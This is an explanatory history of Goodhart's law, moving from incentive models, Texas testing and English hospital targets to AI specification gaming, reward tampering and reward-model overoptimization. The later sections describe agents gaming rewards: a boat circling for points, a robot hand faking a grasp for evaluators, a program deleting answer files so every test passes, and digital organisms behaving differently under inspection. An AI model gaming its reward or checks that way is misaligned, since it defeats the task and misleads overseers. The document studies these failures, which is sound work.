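The economist George Baker developed a model that shows more directly how a distorted measure behaves as pressure on it grows. In Gibbons's simple version, doing more of one action does not make another harder, and neither the worker nor the employer minds risk. The vector a lists how much the worker does of each action, f lists each action's value to the employer, and g lists each action's effect on the measure, so output is f·a and the score is g·a. Effort costs the worker |a|²/2, and the employer pays a salary plus b per unit of score.

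The worker chooses a to make b(g·a) − |a|²/2 as large as possible. One more unit of an action earns b times its entry in g and costs as much as the amount the worker already does, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

a = bg

The vector f does not appear, so what the employer values has no influence on what the worker does. The surplus that the two sides can share is output minus the cost of effort. Even a selfish employer has to count that cost, because the salary must be high enough to persuade someone to take the job. Putting a = bg into output and cost gives

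surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

which is greatest at

b = f·g/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the two vectors point the same way, a bonus directs the worker towards valuable actions. If they are at right angles, the best bonus is zero.

On the telephone helpline, the first action is learning the product and the second is cutting callers off. Each unit of either action adds one closed call to the count, so g = (1, 1). A unit of learning adds one unit of value for callers, and a unit of cutting them off destroys half a unit, so f = (1, −0.5). Then f·g = 0.5 and |g|² = 2, so the best bonus is f·g/|g|² = 0.25.

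| Bonus | Closed calls | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A company that could reward output directly would achieve a surplus of 0.625, ten times the surplus from the best bonus on closed calls. The surplus is negative if the bonus on closed calls is above 0.5, and the company would then do better to pay no bonus.

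Output, however, never falls. It equals 0.5b, so it rises in proportion to the bonus, and each closed call still corresponds to a quarter of a unit of output at every bonus. The whole loss comes from the cost of effort, which grows with the square of the bonus. The model therefore explains why an employer can reward a bad measure too strongly, but it does not produce overoptimization.

A small change to the example does make the true goal turn downwards. Suppose that an employee can learn only 0.25 units of useful information about the product. Up to a bonus of 0.25, the results are the same as before. Beyond that, the employee responds to a larger bonus only by cutting off more calls, because there are no honest ways left to raise the score. Output falls from 0.125 to zero at a bonus of 0.5 and then goes negative, while the count of closed calls keeps rising.

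Baker's model also shows that a measure's past correlation with the goal is a poor guide to how well it will work as an incentive. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may move together mostly because the business cycle affects both, and a manager paid on earnings can still neglect work whose benefits take more than a year to appear. Gibbons concludes that a measure is valuable if it leads people to take valuable actions.

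### Test scores in Texas

To test whether a measure still tracks its goal, researchers need a second measure that nobody has a reason to distort. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used the National Assessment of Educational Progress to check scores on the Texas state test. From 1994 Texas tested pupils in most grades every year. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals and in some cases their pay. The national test, which a sample of Texas pupils took, carried no rewards or penalties. Classroom teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while trained consultants gave the national one.

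The two tests use different scales, so Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test it rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. For comparison, small classes in a Tennessee study raised third-grade reading by about 0.25. Pupils elsewhere in the country also improved on the national test, so much of the Texas gain on that test was not specific to the state.

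The results in mathematics were more favourable to Texas. Fourth-graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test, well above the national trend, although their gains on the state test were still much larger. The comparison between the two tests is less exact than for reading, because the national figures run from 1992 to 1996 and the state test was not fully in place until halfway through that period. Eighth-graders improved only slightly more than pupils nationally.

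The state test also gave a misleading picture of inequality in fourth-grade reading. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on that test, and the state's education commissioner credited Texas with closing the gap, but the gap hardly changed on the national test.

The tests might disagree for innocent reasons. The state test followed the Texas curriculum, so pupils could have learned more of that curriculum without improving as much on a national test. Schools that hold back weak pupils also raise the average in later grades. Lower motivation on a test without stakes is a less likely cause, since it should affect every year about equally. Klein and colleagues did not try to establish the cause, but they noted that the state's questions were very similar from year to year and that Texas teachers reported spending an especially large amount of class time on test preparation.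 Daniel Koretz and others had already linked high-stakes tests to distorted scores and a narrower curriculum.

A few months earlier, another team at RAND, the research organization where Klein worked, had praised Texas's results on the national test. This team, led by David Grissmer, found that Texas pupils scored higher than pupils in other states once it adjusted for family background. The two reports asked different questions, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as seemingly contradictory. Grissmer's finding can be true even if most of the rise on the state test was inflation.

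Haney reported a starker divergence in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils who passed all three parts of the state's exit test rose by 20 percent, while the share who passed all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. Some of that fall could be due to a change in who took the college-readiness test. Toenjes and Dworkin (2002) disputed Haney's account in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*. The comparison by Klein and colleagues is better evidence because the national test used representative samples.

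Some school staff cheated. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt later searched Chicago's test records for such cheating, looking for classes with both an unexpected jump in scores and suspicious patterns of identical answers. They concluded that cheating became more common when the stakes rose.

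### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment of 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss those who failed. Critics called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

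Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, found large improvements in the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Some ambulance services had reached 40 percent of life-threatening cases within the eight-minute target. After the target began to count towards their published ratings, even the worst services reached nearly 70 percent.

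Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that staff had manipulated the figures. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of recorded responses should decline smoothly as times get longer, but in these services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. In 2004–05 the official figures showed that 96 percent of emergency patients met the four-hour limit, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said their visit had met it. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organizations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

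The most serious case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument almost exactly. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood's list includes drafting in extra staff while officials measured performance, which is not clearly gaming because it must have helped the patients who came that week. Bevan and Hood also found no systematic audit of the official figures, and concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

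A comparison with Scotland gives better evidence on planned treatment. England and Scotland had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. Scotland had a limit of 12 months, at first stricter than England's, but did not back it with similar penalties. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The share of waiting patients who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England, depending on the data. The lower estimate is a cut of about 20 percent from the 1997 level. For waits of over a year, the cut was about 60 percent.

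The choice of data matters because the two countries counted patients differently. Scotland's published figures left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had turned down an offered date or whom doctors judged a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 percent of everyone waiting. Almost nobody in the published figures waited longer than a year, but Scotland missed its own limit when the excluded patients were counted. Even an indicator with mild consequences can therefore make performance look better than it is.

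Propper and colleagues also used discharge records, which neither government used to judge performance. These records cover the wait from the doctor's decision to admit the patient until the admission, including any time the hospital had suspended the patient from the official list. Suspending a patient therefore could not shorten the recorded wait. The English improvement also appeared in these records, so manipulation of the official list cannot explain all of it.

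*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) then looked for harm elsewhere. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. Patients who would have been treated quickly waited about one day longer. Planned admissions rose by 11 percent, while emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change measurably. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients.

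The fall in heart-attack deaths complicates the comparison, because a limit on waits for planned operations has no obvious way of saving people who arrive with a heart attack. English hospitals were probably improving for other reasons too, and those reasons might also have shortened waits. The team partly addressed this by comparing hospitals within England. It measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 percent, or about 40 extra patients a quarter at an average hospital, which links the extra treatment more closely to the target.

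The same pressure increased suspensions from the waiting list by about 2 percent and removals by nearly 3 percent. Propper and colleagues thought these increases either reflected better management of the lists or were too small to affect patients' health overall, since death rates did not rise with pressure. But their measures covered only patients whom hospitals had treated, so they would have missed anyone who was removed from the list and never treated in hospital.

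*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a second comparison, between England and Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. According to Propper and colleagues, this comparison also showed that targets reduced waits.

The waiting-time target probably worked better than the Texas tests because a shorter wait is part of what patients want, while a test score is only a sign of what pupils know. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the goal was small. Propper and colleagues suggest other reasons: nearly everyone agreed that waits were too long, hospitals knew the limits years ahead and could reorganize, and the government was spending more on health. The improvement remained when they adjusted for spending, but they could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties. The broader star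 rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score for each organization, was less obviously connected to good care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult critical care.

### Which claims had support by 2010

The evidence was strongest for the claim that high stakes can weaken the link between an indicator and its goal. Texas pupils gained much less on the national test than on the state test, and English emergency patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed. But high stakes do not always destroy the link, since the official waiting times still reflected a real improvement after they became a target with severe penalties.

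The suspensions and removals in English hospitals and the cheating in Chicago also gave some direct support to Campbell's claim that damage grows with use. But real progress increased along with the distortion. The English hospitals under the most pressure also treated more patients, and the harsh English system shortened waits more than the mild Scottish one.

The evidence that the work itself suffers was weaker. Care for the eye patients clearly did, but Texas pupils' reading scores on the national test did not fall, and English death rates did not rise. These are fairly crude measures of schooling and care, so they could easily miss a loss of curiosity or a patient left in pain.

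The field studies could not isolate people's reactions as the cause of the distortion, because everyone in them knew about the targets. The jump in ambulance times at exactly eight minutes is hard to explain except as a reaction to the target, but it does not show that proxies fail only when people react to them. No one had tested whether independent checks prevent damage. The national test and the discharge records helped researchers detect or rule out distortion afterwards, but that does not show that they discouraged it.

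No field study tracked the true goal as pressure rose from light to extreme, as the modified helpline example does on paper. The government cut the English limit on waits from 18 months to six, with real benefits, but the evidence does not show how much further it could have tightened the limit before patients were worse off.

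## 2016–2019: Specification gaming and the four ways a proxy fails

The studies of schools and hospitals left open whether a proxy can fail when nobody reacts to it. Between 2016 and 2019, machine-learning researchers described many programs that did well on the objective their designers had written down but defeated its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The result resembles the nail factory that met its target with giant nails, except that a program that plays a racing game, unlike a factory manager, has no understanding of what its target is for.

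### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward for reinforcement learning and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

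The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The boat could keep scoring by circling in the lagoon because the targets there reappeared, so it could collect the same points repeatedly instead of following the course. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is an intermediate reward that makes the final goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To build a potential-based reward, a designer gives every position on the course a number for progress and rewards the agent at each step with the change in that number. Under this scheme, a boat that sails from 10 to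 15 and back to 10 gains five points and then loses them, so a full circle earns nothing, whereas the boat in the lagoon kept the points from every circle.

The score was probably a reasonable proxy for human players. OpenAI pointed out that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so a program that imitated them would do the same. Human players' high scores therefore went with finishing partly because they wanted to finish. When OpenAI trained the agent on the score alone, the link between scoring and finishing disappeared. Steele's wedding rings similarly fail to predict births because the link depends on a custom that the new policy does not preserve.

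### Creatures that never jumped

Designers of evolutionary programs had seen such failures much earlier. In digital evolution, a computer makes many copies of a design with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and builds the next generation from the copies that scored best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the results. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped they would develop legs or snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed.

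Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. The first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. To rule out towers, Krcah instead measured how high a creature raised the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better without jumping. Krcah watched them and saw that they were long thin poles with a heavy head. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air.

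Krcah's correction, like the Soviet planners' switch from the weight of nails to their number, removed one distortion but allowed another. Lehman and colleagues explain more generally that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and an undirected search usually finds the simpler solution first. A creature has to coordinate several joints at the right moment to jump, whereas a long pole falls over with hardly any control.

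### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Some goals are hard to write down as a formula, but developers can try to learn them from people instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using the method that developers later applied to language models. Their reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The team taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

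OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same project, describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand. It instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. (*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) retells the case with a claw and a ball.) The reward was the reward model's prediction of what the evaluators would prefer. The evaluators saw a flat image in which depth was hard to judge, so a hand in front of the object earned the same approval as a hand around it. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

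The reward model had learned the evaluators' judgements correctly, but those judgements were wrong, so a better reward model would not have helped. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the mismatch was between the labels and what people intended.

A second failure in the project came from the timing of the feedback. When the team collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels in these tests, so no evaluator had misjudged a clip. But the reward model was trained only on a beginner's play and captured only part of what makes play good. As the agent improved, its play moved further from that training data. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers need to keep collecting feedback while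 the agent learns.

### Krakovna's catalogue

By 2018 such stories filled several separate lists. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged them into *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list open to contributions. Each entry describes a system that literally satisfies its stated objective but doesn't do what the designer intended. Krakovna acknowledged that specification gaming is a "somewhat vague category" and included only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor.

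The list is useful evidence that these failures happen with different algorithms and tasks. It cannot show how often they happen, because nobody counted the experiments in which a simple objective worked. Readers also send in the most striking stories, and a later note on the catalogue reports a number of new submissions after a burst of public attention, so the number of entries depends partly on publicity. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and described the result as a "greatest hits" collection. They think a gap between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but this does not show how common such gaps are across all experiments.

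The restriction to clear hacks biases the catalogue in a less obvious way, by leaving out small failures. Suppose a company uses a slightly noisy test to pick the best of a hundred designs, and the winner is good but not as good as its test result suggested. The proxy has misled the company, but nobody would submit this to the catalogue. A reader of the catalogue would therefore conclude that proxy failures are rare and spectacular, even though some proxies may fail slightly all the time.

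Campbell's anecdotes had similar weaknesses. In the 1970s, the usual explanation for a proxy's failure was that people respond to being controlled, but nobody in the CoastRunners experiment was responding to control. Even one well-documented case of this kind is enough to show that a proxy can fail without a person trying to beat it, which Campbell's anecdotes could not show.

### Whether researchers got the idea from Goodhart

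*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published six months before the boat race appeared, listed reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It described six ways reward hacking can arise and illustrated several with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might close its eyes. A more complicated system has more bugs to exploit, and a learned reward can be absurdly high for some unusual input. An objective can also reinforce itself, as when a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular. The reward is also stored or computed in physical parts, such as sensors or transistors, and a capable agent could tamper with them.

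The remaining source on the list is Goodhart's law. A designer might reward the cleaning robot for using bleach because it normally cleans more when it uses more. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues warn that a correlation that holds in ordinary circumstances can break down under strong optimization. This is close to Goodhart's remark about regularities under pressure. But the sentence they quote as his law is a version of Strathern's, and they cite a 1984 book by Goodhart as its source. They do not cite Strathern, Campbell, or Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of distorted incentives.

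Most of their other examples came from within computer science. In one, researchers tried to evolve a timekeeping circuit, but it became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Theorists had also studied wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Sims's falling creatures date from 1994, three years before Strathern wrote her sentence. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) reports that many funny stories about reward hacking were already circulating among digital evolution researchers and helped inspire the collection by Lehman and colleagues. It mentions Goodhart's law as something similar that was well known in economics.

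Researchers seem to have encountered the problem in their own programs and borrowed the name for it afterwards. Citations are not conclusive evidence of this, because people do not cite every idea they hear in conversation. If this is what happened, nobody used Goodhart's or Campbell's law to forecast these failures. The laws still deserve some credit, because economists, evaluators and programmers independently reached much the same conclusion.

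Amodei and colleagues also argued that the causes of wrong objectives are worth studying because the same few keep recurring. They were answering the objection that the cases may have nothing in common except careless designers, and that the remedy is simply to choose a better objective each time. But some of their six sources describe where the reward comes from, while others describe why its link with the goal breaks, and they present one source, the feedback loop, as a special case of another, Goodhart's law. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant proposed a more systematic division into four variants of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant worked out in more detail the following year.

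### Regressional: selecting for noise

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a goal, G, but can see only a proxy, M. The regulator keeps every option whose proxy value is at least some threshold c and rejects the rest. Optimization gets stronger as c rises. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

An option can have a high M because its G is high or because its noise is high. Anyone who selects for M therefore selects for some of each, and the winner's G will usually be lower than its M. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected goal at a proxy value of m is

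E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

Suppose the goal G and the noise each have a variance of 1. An option with M = 3 then has an expected G of 1.5. This also follows from symmetry, because the goal and the noise have identical distributions, so each contributes half of M on average. At M = 6, the expected G is 3. If the noise has a variance of 4 instead, the expected G at M = 3 is only 0.6.

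The same model describes best-of-n sampling. With both variances equal to 1, the highest of 1,000 proxy values is about 4.6 on average, and the option with that value has an expected G of about 2.3. Choosing by G directly would give about 3.2. Choosing by the proxy therefore achieves 71 percent of the possible gain, and with these normal distributions the percentage is the same for any n.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four variants because it appears whenever a proxy is inexact. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* counts it among "over-optimization mistakes", but that label doesn't suit the simple model, where the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy and the regulator should always take the option with the highest M. The mistake would be to believe that this option's true value is 3 when it is more likely to be about 1.5. The continued rise relies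 on normal noise, and later work showed that the goal can stop rising if the error is heavy-tailed.

Goodhart's central banks may have experienced this variant when they chose the measure of money with the most stable record.

### Extremal: leaving familiar conditions

A proxy can also fail because its very high values occur only in unusual conditions, where its usual relationship with the goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this extremal failure into two types, based on whether better data from ordinary conditions could have revealed the problem.

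In the version they call model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned too simple an approximation of it. Suppose that a developer studies answers of up to 100 words and finds that longer ones are more useful. The true usefulness of an answer is

G = x − x²/20

where x is its length in hundreds of words. At 100 words G is 0.95, so the rule "usefulness equals x" is wrong by only 5 percent, and the developer adopts it as the proxy. Then the developer starts selecting for length:

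| Length in words | Proxy | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0 |

The squared term was too small to notice in the original data, but it dominates for long answers. Selection helps well beyond the lengths the developer studied, then becomes harmful after 1,000 words. The example meets the definition of overoptimization even though the proxy has no noise and nobody is trying to fool the developer. Very precise measurements of short answers could have revealed the squared term, but in practice random variation would probably have hidden it.

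In the other version, a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point, and perfect knowledge of ordinary conditions does not help. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, which have one relationship near the ground and another above the layer of air that the ground affects. Their simple model is

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

where x and y are constants. If a is 10, x is 0 and y is −5, the goal reaches 10 when the proxy does and falls to 6 when the proxy reaches 11. After that it starts rising again, and by M = 16 it is 11, higher than before the drop. A change of regime therefore doesn't always make the strongest optimization the worst. That depends on what the relationship looks like on the far side of the boundary, where the regulator has no data.

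The regressional and extremal variants can occur without anybody gaming the proxy. In the length example, the answers would have been just as long if nobody had measured them, and selecting among them is enough to cause the failure. A machine learning developer therefore cannot make a proxy safe just by making sure that nobody wants to cheat. Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas all explained the failure of indicators by changes in behaviour, as when banks bid for deposits, police officers hid complaints, and workers came to expect inflation. Campbell's example of an honest school program that admitted the lowest scorers does show the regressional effect, but he didn't include that effect in his law.

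### Causal: changing the proxy without the goal

In the causal variant, the regulator intervenes instead of only selecting among existing options, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Someone who wants a warm room can carry a thermometer around the house and select the room with the highest reading. Holding a match under the thermometer is an intervention that would raise the reading further without warming the room. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can break the link.

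**The regulator changes a shared cause.** Two school tests may agree because both depend partly on general skill at taking tests. Suppose each score is the sum of this skill and an independent error, and that the skill and both errors each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is 0.5. If a teacher trains all the pupils to the same high level of skill, only the errors vary, so the correlation falls to zero. One score no longer helps predict the other, although the pupils may be better off.

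**The regulator changes something between the goal and the proxy.** On the telephone helpline, solving a problem pleases the caller, and a pleased caller gives a high rating. A company that sends every caller a gift can raise the ratings without solving any more problems. If the gift pleases everyone equally, the company also can no longer tell from the ratings whose problem the employee solved.

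**The regulator changes the proxy itself.** In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters the grades, which doesn't change what students learn but makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

A regulator that understands the system perfectly can still create a causal failure. For example, a company with an accurate model of the wind in a valley might build windmills where the model predicts strong wind. If it builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and the model's predictions no longer hold. If a regulator only selects, even a completely wrong view of the causes doesn't create a causal failure. The mistake adds noise or hides a change of regime, so the failure is regressional or extremal.

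### Adversarial: other agents with other goals

In the adversarial variant, the proxy stops tracking the regulator's goal because another agent has different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a proxy for their own reasons from agents whom the regulator rewards for raising it.

They give the name "Campbell's law" to a model of an agent that exploits the proxy without being paid. The regulator's proxy contains an irrelevant component X, and the agent chooses a measure of its own after seeing the regulator's:

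regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

Suppose an editor wants good articles but is also swayed by how catchy a title is (X). An advertiser who knows this submits articles that promote a product and have catchy titles. The editor selects for quality plus catchiness and ends up publishing a lot of advertising. The advertiser's measure may be useless before the editor's selection. If X averages zero, the measure has no correlation with the amount of promotion across all articles. The correlation becomes positive only among the articles the editor keeps, because those tend to have a high X.

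Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell because he wrote about "corruption pressures", which exist only when someone benefits from corrupting an indicator. Campbell's law therefore belongs in the adversarial class, but their particular model fits his examples less well. Officials paid the Texarkana contractors for higher scores, and the contractors raised the scores without inserting their own aims into someone else's selection process.

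That is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. In a story that they treat as doubtful history, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the model, the payment adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's original goal:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's proxy

The agent then looks for a cause of the proxy that the regulator ignored, such as cobra breeding, and increases it. An agent can also produce a cobra effect by selection alone. A hospital that earns a bonus for its survival rate could raise that rate by turning away the sickest patients, without changing its care.

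The adversarial class is therefore very broad. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* asks whether such different cases belong together, citing executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae who inflated earnings statements to earn bonuses. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the earlier laws were not formally stated, so their own categories do not exactly match what Goodhart or Campbell discussed.

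### Sorting the cases

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the reward is mistakenly high for some undesired behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction. Some safety researchers have used the taxonomy to classify gaming as usually an extremal failure, because the agent has reached a situation the designer did not have in mind, and tampering as a causal one, because the agent changes the reward by a route that bypasses the goal.

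By this rule, the boat race is extremal. The game counted the points correctly and the agent did not tamper with the counter. Following the track scored better than small variations on it, but circling in the lagoon scored better still. The lagoon was a change of regime, because the relationship between points and progress in the race was different there. Players who try to finish hardly ever go there, so nobody could have seen the difference from their scores. Krcah's poles are extremal too, because a small creature can get its lowest block far off the ground only by jumping, while a long pole can do it without jumping.

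Lehman and colleagues report a clear example of a causal failure. An evolutionary program was repairing faulty software, and its fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score. Deleting the files changed the proxy directly, as when the teacher alters the grades.

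The robot hand is harder to classify. A real grasp produces a certain picture, the evaluator approves the picture, and the approval leads to reward. The agent produced the picture without the grasp, which makes this a causal failure in the middle of the chain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also counts interference with the reward model's observations as tampering. But the agent did not touch the camera; it only moved the hand, as the task required, and the reward model wrongly gave one of the positions a high reward. Described this way, the case is ordinary reward gaming, and so extremal. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", which sounds adversarial.

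All three descriptions can be right because two processes are involved. The training algorithm selects among possible policies, as a regulator selects among options, and in the robot-hand case it selected one from a region where approval no longer tracked successful grasping. The chosen policy then acts in the world, and its actions can break the link between the goal and the reward. The case is also adversarial only if one regards the policy as an agent with its own goal. The cobra model then fits fairly well, because the developers rewarded approval and the policy used a cause of approval that they had ignored, the position of the hand relative to the camera.

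Another of Lehman and colleagues' stories makes it even harder to say what counts as an adversary. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving simple digital organisms and wanted to stop them from reproducing faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop reproducing, which let them pass the test. When he made the test inputs resemble normal ones, some organisms began to perform at random the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could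 still use the task to reproduce faster afterwards.

An inspector would call this fraud if employees did it, and it closely resembles how English hospitals drafted in extra staff while officials were measuring them. Yet the organisms were short programs that could not have understood the test. They came to behave differently under inspection because only the mutants that did so survived. Campbell's pattern of corruption can therefore arise without anyone intending it, when two selection processes favour different things and one can adapt to the other.

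Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four variants often occur together. The regressional, extremal and causal variants describe how the link between proxy and goal breaks. The adversarial variant describes an agent who breaks that link, which the agent has to do through one of the other three mechanisms. The helpline employee who already knows everything about the product, and responds to a larger bonus by cutting off callers, is an adversary who takes the company into a new regime.

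The variants overlap, but they imply different outcomes for the true goal as optimization gets stronger. With purely regressional error and normally distributed noise, the goal keeps rising at a fixed fraction of the proxy's rate. If the policy moves into unfamiliar conditions, the goal can rise for a while and then fall. If the policy has found a way to change the proxy directly, the goal may stay level while the proxy climbs. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both the proxy and the goal throughout training, whereas the accounts of boats, poles and robot hands mostly record only the final outcome.

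## 2020–2026: Measuring how the true reward rises and then falls

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues measured both the proxy and the goal while training models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to change how strongly each policy was optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

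Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, they preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward was correlated with worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from one policy that had moved 250 nats from the starting model, a distance that best-of-n sampling could reach only with about 10¹⁰⁹ draws per prompt.

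Optimizing against a reward model can still be useful despite this decline. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), optimized against a later version of the reward model, beat the human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries won 43 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, the word-overlap formula. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post, kept the one that scored highest on each measure, and asked labelers to judge the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Even when nobody was optimizing for ROUGE, its agreement with labelers fell from about 57 percent on summaries from models trained by imitation to about 50 percent, the level of chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. The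 old relationship between ROUGE and labelers' judgments did not carry over to the new kind of summary, much as Hacche's equation for M3 failed after the banks changed.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Fitting a formula to a human-judged curve takes many points, and each point takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that Ouyang and colleagues had trained. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

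They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The policy never received a gold score during training, but the researchers could track the true reward by computing gold scores for its answers. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a true reward of 1 means a gain of one standard deviation.

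The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas described the true reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Researchers also use β for the size of the KL penalty, which is a separate quantity.

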